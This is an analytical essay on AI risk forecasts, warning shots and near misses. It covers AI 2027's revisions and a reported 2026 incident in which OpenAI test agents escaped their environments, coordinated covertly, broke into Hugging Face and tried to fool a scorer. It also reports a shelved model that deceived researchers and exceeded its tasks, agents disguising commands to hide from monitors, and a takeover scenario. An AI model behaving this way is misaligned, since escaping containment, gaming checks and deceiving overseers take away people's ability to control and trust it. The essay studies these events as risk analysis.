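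## Predictions and conditional warnings in the AI debate

A written record of a warning is not much use if readers can't tell whether the warning is a forecast or conditional. People who warn about AI often leave this unclear, and some have had to clarify it later.

### Sleepwalk bias

The philosopher Stefan Schubert argued in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) that forecasters tend to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster. He called this error **sleepwalk bias** because the forecasters expect people to sleepwalk into the disaster. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, forecasts that the world would run out of resources, and Y2K.

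Schubert gives two causes of overly pessimistic forecasts. It is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will try to stop it. Forecasters also shift between categorical forecasts and conditional warnings, and a good warning is too pessimistic when read as a forecast.

Schubert also suggests that this confusion may be useful. Listeners know that people will do something about a looming disaster, so "if nobody acts, disaster follows" describes a situation they don't expect to arise. A high probability of disaster that already accounts for everyone's efforts to prevent it is more alarming, and Schubert thinks this may be why people predict disasters instead of warning about them. Dupuy also finds the conditional form too weak, though for a different reason, and neither offers measurements. Schubert's objection applies only to warnings with an unlikely condition, and most listeners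 can easily imagine a condition such as "if governments do no more than they have promised."

Commenters on the post listed disasters that people did walk into, including the First World War, the sinking of the Titanic and the 2008 financial crisis. Schubert replied that he had never denied that sleepwalking happens. He claimed only that people on average expect it more often than it occurs.

That is a claim about frequency, so a handful of examples can't settle it. One commenter pointed out that it would take a representative sample of warnings and their outcomes, which is hard to collect. The same commenter counted climate change as a disaster that had happened despite the warnings. Another questioned whether it had happened, and a third answered that it was still going on, citing dying coral reefs. If people can't agree on how to judge such a well-known warning, they will struggle to judge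 a few hundred others.

Old warnings are also easy to misremember. A commenter quoted the cartoonist Scott Adams, who claimed that humanity always avoids slow-moving disasters it can see coming and gave Malthus's prediction of famine as an example. Someone else objected that Malthus had predicted famine only if the population grew without limit, and had said that such growth was avoidable. If so, Adams mistook a conditional warning for a failed forecast.

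Another problem with Schubert's examples is that sleepwalk bias, or underestimating how hard people will work to prevent a disaster, is only one reason a forecast can fail. The forecaster may also have overestimated the danger. Y2K involved both errors, because some governments did more than expected at the last minute and the early estimates for embedded chips were far too high.

In April 2016 Schubert added a list of circumstances that make sleepwalking more likely. The catastrophe may arrive too fast for people to react, they may be unable to tell whether it is coming, or it may seem less pressing than their immediate concerns. Conflict may keep them from cooperating, each may leave the work to others, or the problem may be technically harder than they thought. He named artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, as a possible example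 of a danger that is hard to see. Rivalry between companies and between countries could also make conflict a factor with AI. So even if forecasters are too gloomy on average, they may not be too gloomy about AI.

Schubert concluded cautiously that people who worry about existential risk might suffer from the bias, but might also have thought about it enough to overcome it or even overcorrect. He warned against relaxing, because optimistic predictions can defeat themselves too. With the response function g(*a*) = 0.6 − 0.5*a* from the earlier example, a forecaster who announced a reassuring 10 percent chance of disaster would leave the true chance at 55 percent.

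### Two people, one danger, two numbers

People in the AI debate often ask one another for their **p(doom)**, the probability they give to an AI catastrophe. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a post on the blog The Unfolding Atlas, recommends more specific forecasts, each conditional on a different response, because governments, companies and philanthropists read such forecasts and can change the outcome.

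The blogger also uses the idea of self-defeating forecasts to explain why climate scientists often sound gloomier in the popular media than in their papers. A public forecast that allowed for new technology and regulation might calm the worries that produce them. This may be true of some scientists, though journalists also tend to choose the most alarming quotation.

A commenter on the post agreed that people make too few conditional forecasts, but denied that unconditional ones are paradoxical. The commenter argued that there is usually a fixed point, meaning a forecast that stays accurate after it is announced, even when many numbers are announced together. There may be no fixed point if someone sets out to thwart the forecast, such as a friend who runs a half-marathon in any time except the one you predicted.

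Grunberg and Modigliani's result supports the commenter, but a correct categorical forecast may still be the wrong kind to give a government. A minister who hears that the chance of disaster is 40 percent, with everyone's reactions included, doesn't learn how much a new treaty would lower it. Conditional forecasts are worth making because they estimate such effects.

A single number also doesn't show what people disagree about. Suppose Ann and Ben both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50 percent if governments do little and 5 percent if they impose strict limits. Ann's overall estimate will be higher than Ben's because she doubts that governments will act and he expects them to.

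| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe if governments do little | 50% | 50% |
| Catastrophe if they impose strict limits | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that they impose strict limits | 20% | 80% |
| p(doom) | 41% | 14% |

Ann's figure is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 5 = 41 percent, and Ben's is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 5 = 14 percent. They disagree only about politics, but anyone who heard only these totals would think Ann was far more worried about the technology. If every government imposed strict limits tomorrow, both would say 5 percent. They also have equally good reason to campaign for limits, because each believes making strict limits ten percentage points more likely would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.5 points.

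Like Ben, Carl says 14 percent, but he thinks the danger is the same whatever governments do, so he has no reason to campaign for anything. Decisions depend on the difference between the conditional figures, which can't be worked out from p(doom) alone.

A low p(doom) is dangerous only if listeners mistake it for a sign that their help isn't needed. The blogger gives the example of the footballer Mohamed Salah, who still tries to score when bookmakers expect Liverpool to win, because he knows the odds already include his goals. Ben's 14 percent likewise includes the work of people who lobby for limits, and it would rise if they all stopped lobbying when they heard it.

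Real figures rarely come with this explanation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü's report *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* ("He risked everything to give a warning") quotes him as saying that the present course has about a 70 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe such as human extinction. Because he specifies the present course, his figure corresponds to the 50 percent in the first row of the table, not to Ann's or Ben's total. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent could be either a figure for the present course or a total, and it concerns an AI takeover, which need not kill everyone, so readers can't tell from the two numbers how far the men disagree.

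Conditional forecasts can understate how much strict limits on AI would help. Governments might impose such limits only after a terrible accident, in which case many of the futures with strict limits would be ones in which AI had already proved unusually dangerous. The chance of catastrophe in those futures could then be high even if the limits helped a great deal. Boeken and colleagues' condition excludes this kind of hidden common cause. A forecaster can avoid this problem by saying what would happen if governments imposed the limits now, for whatever reason.

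### No exceptions in the title

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional forecast with no stated probability. "Anyone" includes even the most careful builder, so the title implies that people will survive only if nobody builds superintelligence. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares limit the claim to AI built with anything like today's methods and understanding. People might therefore be able to build it safely after much more research, a possibility the title leaves out.

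The title doesn't forecast whether anyone will build superintelligence. Two readers could both believe it and still have very different values of p(doom) if one expects a worldwide ban and the other expects a race. It also gives no date, so it can't be refuted by the passage of time, only by someone building superintelligence and surviving.

As a warning, the title is unlikely to be self-defeating, and the response it calls for is clear. But a government that can delay superintelligence by five years cannot learn from it whether that would be enough.

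### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues in April 2025, takes the opposite approach and describes a future in great detail. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and during 2027 its systems come to surpass humans at everything. A Chinese rival is two months behind. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the newest model is secretly working against the company, and a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether to slow down.

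The story then has two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer design and humans stay in control.

In the introduction to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that their scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their "goal is predictive accuracy". They also hope to start a conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures". One can sincerely want both, but if readers change course in response, the scenario becomes less accurate, unless its writers anticipated that response.

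They can't have done so fully, because they did not expect so many. In AXRP's *50* (2026), the fiftieth episode of a podcast about AI safety research, Eli Lifland says the response was at about his 90th percentile, meaning he had thought a bigger one had only about a one in ten chance. US Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that he had read the scenario.

Lifland says the team wrote two endings partly to work out what success might look like and which decisions would lead to it. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain of disaster than they were. They considered the race ending more plausible. For a while they tried to write a good ending with a slowdown longer than two or three months, but they couldn't think of a realistic way for the great powers to agree to one.

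Each ending describes one way events could go after the committee's decision, and the same decision could lead elsewhere. The endings are therefore not a pair of conditional forecasts that everyone dies if the race continues and everyone lives if it slows down. Lifland says that the people in the slowdown ending could not be confident that things would go well, and that they partly got lucky. That ending also carries a boxed warning that it "is not a recommendation". The slowdown ending, in which somebody builds superintelligence and humanity survives, also contradicts the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

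Even the shared part of the story is not quite a forecast. Lifland says the team chose what they thought most likely for the main points, then filled in details they knew were improbable. For example, they gave the AI's particular goals a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have worked either, because the story would include too few extraordinary events. Lifland imagines that something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely event will never include it, but if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 percent.

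In the scenario, the leaked memo leads to congressional subpoenas and foreign demands for a pause, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The team therefore doesn't simply assume that people will overlook the danger, though in the race ending they still don't stop AI development.

So far, the team seem to have expected more public reaction than there has been. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that when they checked their predictions in August 2026, their biggest error was about how much attention the public would pay to AI. The survey they had chosen showed no increase. They suspect the survey was a poor measure, because AI seems to them much more prominent than a year earlier. A commenter replied that the survey deserved more trust than the impressions of people surrounded by others who care about AI. The result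 is only weak evidence against sleepwalk bias, because it comes from one survey and the bias concerns what people do when a disaster is close.

### Dates that moved both ways

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for the end of the world. eWeek's *Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity’s End* (2026) described him and his collaborators as "backpedaling" from 2027 and now expecting superintelligence closer to 2034.

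AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) is a reply to articles of this kind. The group complained that journalists had compared its old *most likely year* with a new *median*, the date by which it thought the event was 50 percent likely to have happened. The two can differ by years, because if AI might arrive soon but might also take decades, the most likely year comes well before the median. Some articles had also presented Lifland's figures as Kokotajlo's.

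The group now defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The medians for AGI moved as follows.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about 1.5 years earlier | about 1.5 years earlier |
| August 2026 | little change | little change |

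The 2025 forecasts moved later by about two and a half years for Kokotajlo and three and a half for Lifland. AI Futures Project attributes Kokotajlo's change partly to a conversation with another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. It attributes Lifland's to corrected errors in the group's mathematical model and to evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down. Lifland then moved his date even later because of results from an early version of a new model.

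In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 were coming true at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The figure depends on the averaging method. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but nearly half of those predictions concerned computing power, and Lifland and Kokotajlo did not want it to dominate the result. They later added that data up to July 2026 suggested a figure nearer 75 percent, and the August update put the range at 70 to 90 percent. They were grading their own predictions, though they published the individual results.

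In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it for programming. The update relies heavily on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Kokotajlo had thought that this length doubled every 5.5 months and now thought it doubled every four. He was also impressed by Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6.

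For the August update, the group added methods that don't depend on METR's tests. Their preferred method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated that these programmers now work twice as fast with AI, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. Lifland and colleagues found that Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from this method, from revenue and from METR's measurements, but they admitted that they might unconsciously have chosen estimates that suited their existing views.

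The AI Futures Project moved its dates again, this time earlier, after METR published a report from inside Anthropic. The blogger Zvi describes the update in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He welcomes the earlier dates but disagrees with the group, and thinks it slightly less likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027.

Others think the forecasts are becoming less accurate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI systems manage much shorter tasks in real research than on tests. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* implied. He has little data from Anthropic, so the pattern may not hold everywhere. But if he is right, the group was mistaken about the technology, and its 2026 revisions went in the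 wrong direction.

### Mistaken or self-defeating?

The dates in *AI 2027* might have slipped because people heeded the warning, but the evidence is against it.

Some of the shortfall came too early for any government or company to have caused it by reading the scenario and changing course. The scenario, published in April 2025, predicted that the best AI score on a test of fixing real software faults would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of that year. It reached 74.5 percent. Kokotajlo had also moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, before the scenario was published.

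If the warning had worked on AI companies, they would have bought fewer chips or held back their products. The AI Futures Project's grading suggests otherwise. Computing power was mostly growing as predicted, and OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The leading American companies were within two months of one another, whereas the scenario had put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors. One possible exception is the largest training run, which seemed not to have grown since February 2025. The group was very unsure of this, however, and did not attribute it to caution.

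The group found an error in one of its own graphs of future task lengths. Progress was running at 66 percent of the pace predicted by the faulty curve, but at 104 percent of the pace predicted by a central version of what the model actually implied.

The reasons given for the 2026 revisions also concern what AI can do and how fast it is improving, and most of the revisions moved the dates earlier. If the warnings had persuaded people to slow down, the dates should have moved later. The 2025 forecasts were therefore mostly mistaken, by a moderate amount, rather than self-defeating.

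Lifland credits two readers, Peter Johnson and the pseudonymous blogger titotal, with finding problems in the model of AI timelines. Their criticism influenced the forecast by changing the group's opinion of when AGI would arrive, but it did not affect the actual arrival date.

None of this shows that the warning has failed to reduce the danger, and it is too early to tell whether it has worked. Kokotajlo and Lifland keep revising the dates of technical milestones, but the catastrophe in the scenario comes later and in only one of its endings. If the scenario persuaded companies to take more care, AGI could arrive on schedule without anyone dying. The warning about the "race" ending would then have defeated itself even though the dates were right.

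### As fast as is technically feasible

Until August 2026, it was unclear whether the group's dates were categorical forecasts. Its supporting documents implied that the dates allowed for political obstacles, but Lifland and colleagues admit that they had not thought much about this and that some of them were explicitly assuming there would be no such obstacles. Two of them could therefore have announced the same year and meant different things by it.

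The forecasters now base all their predictions on progress "as fast as is technically feasible", without, for example, a government intervening to slow it. They think this is more informative than guessing how much slowing there will be. It also means readers can't take the August dates as the forecasters' opinion of when AGI will actually arrive.

A month earlier, members of the group had published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario about what governments should do to delay superintelligence until about 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it calls for an international deal and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, so that the most dangerous stage of development lasts perhaps a decade instead of a year. In 2025 the group had used one document both to predict AI development and to steer it. It now has separate documents for forecasting what happens without a slowdown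 and for recommending one.

The new wording also changes how to grade the group's forecasts. One commenter on the August update argued that public attention should not count when judging predicted dates, because it doesn't affect how fast AI improves. This is reasonable for a forecast that assumes full speed, but it would be wrong for a categorical forecast, since an alarmed public might demand a law that slows AI down. Zvi similarly says of the latest dates that AGI will take longer if companies or governments agree to limit the pace.

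A forecast that assumes AI development continues at full speed cannot be proved wrong by people slowing down in response to it, but its errors can become too easy to excuse. OpenAI paused training in August and September 2026 after incidents with its own AI agents, so the condition has already not held exactly. To keep the forecast testable, the group has to estimate how much delay each interruption caused. Its model now simulates the training of the leading AI system, partly to predict the effect of limits on computing power. A two-week pause could explain missing a predicted date by a month or so, but hardly by two years.

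## Near misses and AI warning shots

Smaller accidents and narrow escapes usually precede a catastrophe, so people can learn something about it before it happens. Dupuy thinks such escapes may have helped prevent nuclear war. Many people who warn about AI likewise hope that a frightening but survivable incident will persuade those who remain unconvinced by their arguments.

### Luck or fear

Dupuy says the world came very close to nuclear war several dozen times during the Cold War, and again after it. Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, concluded that deterrence had not worked and that "we lucked out." Dupuy finds this conclusion too hasty. He suggests that the repeated close calls may have protected people by keeping them from getting used to the danger, becoming complacent or believing that the worst would never reach them. He concludes that people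 should stay neither too close to catastrophe nor too far from it.

Near misses matter to Dupuy because they are the closest ordinary experience to his indeterminate future, which contains both the catastrophe and its absence. His daughter once flew from Rio de Janeiro to Paris the day before the same Air France service crashed into the sea. He was still shaken years later, and doubts that he would have felt the same if she had flown a week or a month earlier. An ordinary safe landing isn't considered a near miss. In a near miss, he says, people can see the image of the catastrophe behind its absence. This makes the danger harder to forget, and Jaspers, who warned against being certain of either war or peace, said that only someone who sees the danger and never forgets it can act rationally.

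McNamara's inference depends on how dangerous each close call was. If there were 30 and each had a 10 percent chance of ending in war, the odds of surviving them all were only about 4 percent, which strongly supports his claim that "we lucked out." If each had a 2 percent chance, the odds of survival were about 55 percent. Dupuy thinks each fright made people more careful between crises. Both men could be right, because luck may have decided each crisis while fear made crises rarer. Dupuy says the close calls count both for and against deterrence.

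Looking at who knew about each close call is one way to separate the effects of luck from those of fear. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 caused widespread fear, and within a year Washington and Moscow had set up a direct communications link and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests, as Dupuy would expect. But when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided in September 1983 that a satellite alarm showing American missiles was false, the public didn't hear about it until the 1990s, so the incident couldn't have kept them afraid in the meantime. Fear is part of the explanation if governments became more careful only after the close calls they knew about, and grew careless again as the memory faded. If they behaved much the same either way, McNamara's explanation, luck, is the better one.

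Even if Dupuy is right, nobody could sensibly rely on near misses for protection. Close calls frighten people because they could have ended in war, so relying on them would mean repeatedly risking war.

### "It almost happened" and "it did not happen"

Experiments show that near misses often reassure people, contrary to Dupuy's assumption that they frighten them. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin asked people to imagine deciding whether to buy flood insurance and, in a second study, whether to evacuate before a hurricane. Participants who were also told that they had escaped harm in similar storms by good luck were less likely to protect themselves. The insurance result held for people with a special interest in risk and natural disasters as well as for the general public. In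 the evacuation study, near misses had a strong effect even when the researchers varied the stated probability of damage.

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), the same researchers found that the way a near miss is described can reverse this effect. People who interpreted an escape as a disaster that *did not occur* underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those led by the description to see a disaster that *almost happened* took more precautions. The pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating a house, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

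Nobody knows the odds of nuclear war or of an AI catastrophe, so a decade without either is some evidence that the danger is smaller than people feared, and taking comfort from it isn't necessarily bad reasoning. Feeling safer would be a mistake if the odds were already known, because a house with a 30 percent chance of damage in every storm is no safer after coming through three undamaged. The comfort is also less justified if the decade included accidents that only luck kept small.

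The experiments support Dupuy's mechanism only for near misses that people recognise as near misses. A general who hears that a false alarm was caught in time may instead conclude that the system works, and trust it more. Choices about imaginary hurricanes are also very different from decisions about nuclear weapons, though most people thinking about AI are in a similar position to someone who has never faced the real decision.

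### What a warning shot is supposed to do

In the AI debate, a **warning shot** is a limited harmful incident that alerts people to a larger danger. Unlike a near miss, it causes some harm, but the catastrophe it warns of may still be far away.

People with high hopes for warning shots argue that governments respond more readily to events than to forecasts. After an accident, a politician who proposes restricting a profitable technology can point voters to something that has happened instead of an abstract argument. The accident also removes the need to speculate about whether an AI system could do what one has just done.

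An AI warning shot now looks more likely than it once did, because AI systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others, and one of them may try something ambitious and fail. An older view, associated with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was that no warning would come, because a system clever enough to be a serious danger would also be clever enough to behave well until it could win.

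A warning shot may be ambiguous, and people may draw the wrong lesson from a clear one. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Americans already had plenty of evidence that Soviet science was advancing, but the satellite made that evidence impossible to ignore. The United States responded by racing the Soviet Union, and the budget of its National Science Foundation tripled within two years. An AI incident could similarly persuade a government that it must build stronger systems before its rivals do.

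### The climb to Armageddon

If small failures teach people to be careful, preventing them might be dangerous. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in "AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" that, under certain assumptions, safety work makes the eventual disaster worse.

They start with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. It will help her climb higher but won't keep her from falling, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a death. The version for AI has four premises:

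1. *Certain failure.* A safety failure will occur. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. *Getting worse.* The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one expects the world to be.
3. *Comparison.* One should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people provide safety measures than if they don't.
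4. *Common decency.* If one expects an action to make things go worse, one shouldn't do it.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues don't extend this conclusion to locked doors or sterile surgical instruments, because locking a door doesn't make burglars more powerful. They present the argument as a puzzle and ask anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false.

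Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt the optimist's objection to the first premise, that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, a problem they call bottlenecking. Near-perfect safety also requires much finer control than causing damage does, just as hitting the centre of a dartboard is harder than hitting the board. And even if AI systems become equally good at protecting and harming people, the balance will fluctuate, and a brief lapse by a very powerful system could be enough.

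Another reply challenges the second premise by proposing mitigation, which would limit the damage when AI fails, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that undoing harm is usually harder than preventing it, and that mitigation may also affect the timing of failures. But they concede that some measures both prevent and mitigate harm. Handles on the cliff would make the climb safer and give the climber something to grab as she fell, so she might be better off with them even though she would fall from higher up.

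The most important reply for warning shots is what Cappelen and colleagues call holism, which looks beyond the first failure. In their example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack bigger, but one should obviously save it. Cappelen and colleagues say that holists challenge the comparison premise. But that premise holds in the example, since the first attack is bigger, and the second premise fails, because the world is still better.

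Suppose a failure now would do 10 units of harm, and a failure of a later, stronger system would do 100. The early failure is certain unless people adopt safety measures, which would prevent it and have a probability *s* of also preventing the later one. If the early failure would end the danger, safety measures reduce the expected harm only when 100(1 − *s*) is less than 10, so *s* must be above 90 percent. This high threshold means the argument survives some doubt about whether failure is certain.

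But the early failure may not end the danger. Let *c* be the probability that people later build the stronger system anyway and it fails. The expected loss from going without safety measures now is 10 + 100*c*. If *c* is one half, safety measures are worthwhile once *s* exceeds 40 percent, and if *c* is 90 percent or more, any chance that they work is enough.

Cappelen and colleagues would reply that every later climb without chalk will also end in a low fall, which would keep *c* small. However, a company whose system has just failed in public is very unlikely to go on without safeguards. It will add some and try again, so the second climb will be with chalk, whatever anyone advised about the first. The argument therefore works only if the early failure is an effective warning shot, one that stops the builders or at least slows them a great deal.

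Some safety measures don't make a later failure worse, as chalk can by helping a climber get higher before falling. A monitor can detect and report small failures so that people can learn from them without waiting for a disaster that kills 10,000. A permanent ban on stronger systems limits how much harm a failure could do, and Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research as a possible consequence of their argument. A pause is harder to classify because it may only delay the development of stronger systems.

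### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, offers a test of these ideas. It killed nobody, so it falls far short of a failure in Cappelen and colleagues' sense. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, inside what it believed were isolated environments and with some of its usual safeguards off.

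OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents reached the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

Three outside researchers examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR, the organisation that measures AI task lengths (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of the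 test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models before the incident, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. The scorer didn't include the check the agents were trying to get around, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others. But agents that recognised the attack as outside their task often joined it anyway.

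OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining forbidden access to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on 27 June led staff to a test in which agents were using such a board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July the agents' activity made an internal service fail. The leaders handling the outage did not realise that the agents had been communicating. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, one day before the events that led to the break-in. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) calls these warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on.

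As the hurricane experiments would suggest, each time the agents did something alarming and little harm followed, staff dealt with the immediate fault. The signs look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, since a busy security team sees many false alarms. Still, OpenAI admits that some of the signs should have triggered an earlier response.

### Halfway to what?

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) used the same phrase, but people disagreed about what the incident warned of.

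In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra compares the attack with the cheating that AI systems were known for six months earlier, such as a single agent editing a test so that it passed. She writes that the attack feels more than halfway from that cheating to a full AI takeover. She fears that after another jump of that size, agents might hide a lasting operation inside an AI company, bring newer models into it, and gradually gain control of the company's work. She thinks that within six months agents will probably be capable of hiding such an operation.

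Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, drew a milder conclusion. He wrote, as quoted in Fortune (2026), that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had explored somewhat cautiously. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, said in November that the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI was "close to zero", according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). So Delangue, whose company the agents attacked, sees a disaster that did not happen, although one of the investigators thinks a disaster is getting closer.

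The incident can't settle the disagreement between Cotra and Delangue. It shows that agents can cooperate on a large scale against their instructions when their safeguards are weak, but not that they want power or could keep it if people tried to take it back. Cotra's "halfway" is a judgement about how far behaviour has changed, and nobody can convert it into a probability. Delangue's figure is also a personal estimate, and his business depends on people sharing AI models freely.

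Cotra doubts that the next warning will be as clear. These agents were trying to deceive an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people, though they could have. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent disguised one command as another, though only in what looked like small tests. AI companies might also play down what they find.

The investigation also had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the very restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access that American air crash investigators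 get.

### Pauses, and a shelved model

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company also required automatic monitoring of its stronger agents' reasoning during training and tests.

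In September another research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its new environments, fixed the flaws they found, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, said a separate review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs.

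OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

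Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it is the first public OpenAI model the company rates "high" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI. Because of the risks, OpenAI added monitoring and stricter filters. This partly fits the comparison premise, since better safeguards helped OpenAI release a system with a new level of risk. But the safety work also took time, and without it customers might have had GPT-6.1 in October, with its faults.

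Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while smaller research continued. Dario Amodei said the delay "was not caused by any safety incidents" and that Anthropic had decided to require better safeguards first. Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

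### Warnings, incidents or money

OpenAI's August pause is the easiest to explain, because the company gave two reasons for it, the attack and the abilities of its upcoming Astra model. Arguments about dangerous agents had circulated for years, yet OpenAI had not applied its monitoring to the tests in which the attack began. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

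The earlier warnings still helped. Because people had worried about such behaviour, OpenAI had built the monitoring system, and METR and Redwood had researchers ready to interpret what happened. Without that preparation, OpenAI might have treated the attack as an ordinary security failure and only repaired the flaws.

Safety and commercial interests favored the same decision on GPT-6.1, because a model that exceeds its authority is both dangerous and a poor product for businesses. OpenAI's choice is therefore weak evidence of how much profit the company would give up for safety alone.

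Anthropic's delay is harder to interpret. It fits Amodei's earlier warnings, as he had been calling for a slower pace since September, but it also came eleven days after the company had raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* cites the *Semafor* editor Reed Albergotti, who argues that slowing down helps the AI companies because each new model costs much more than the last, and investors see a clearer path to profit without an endless race. Critics have long accused Anthropic of wanting rules that protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas the public is watching this debate closely.

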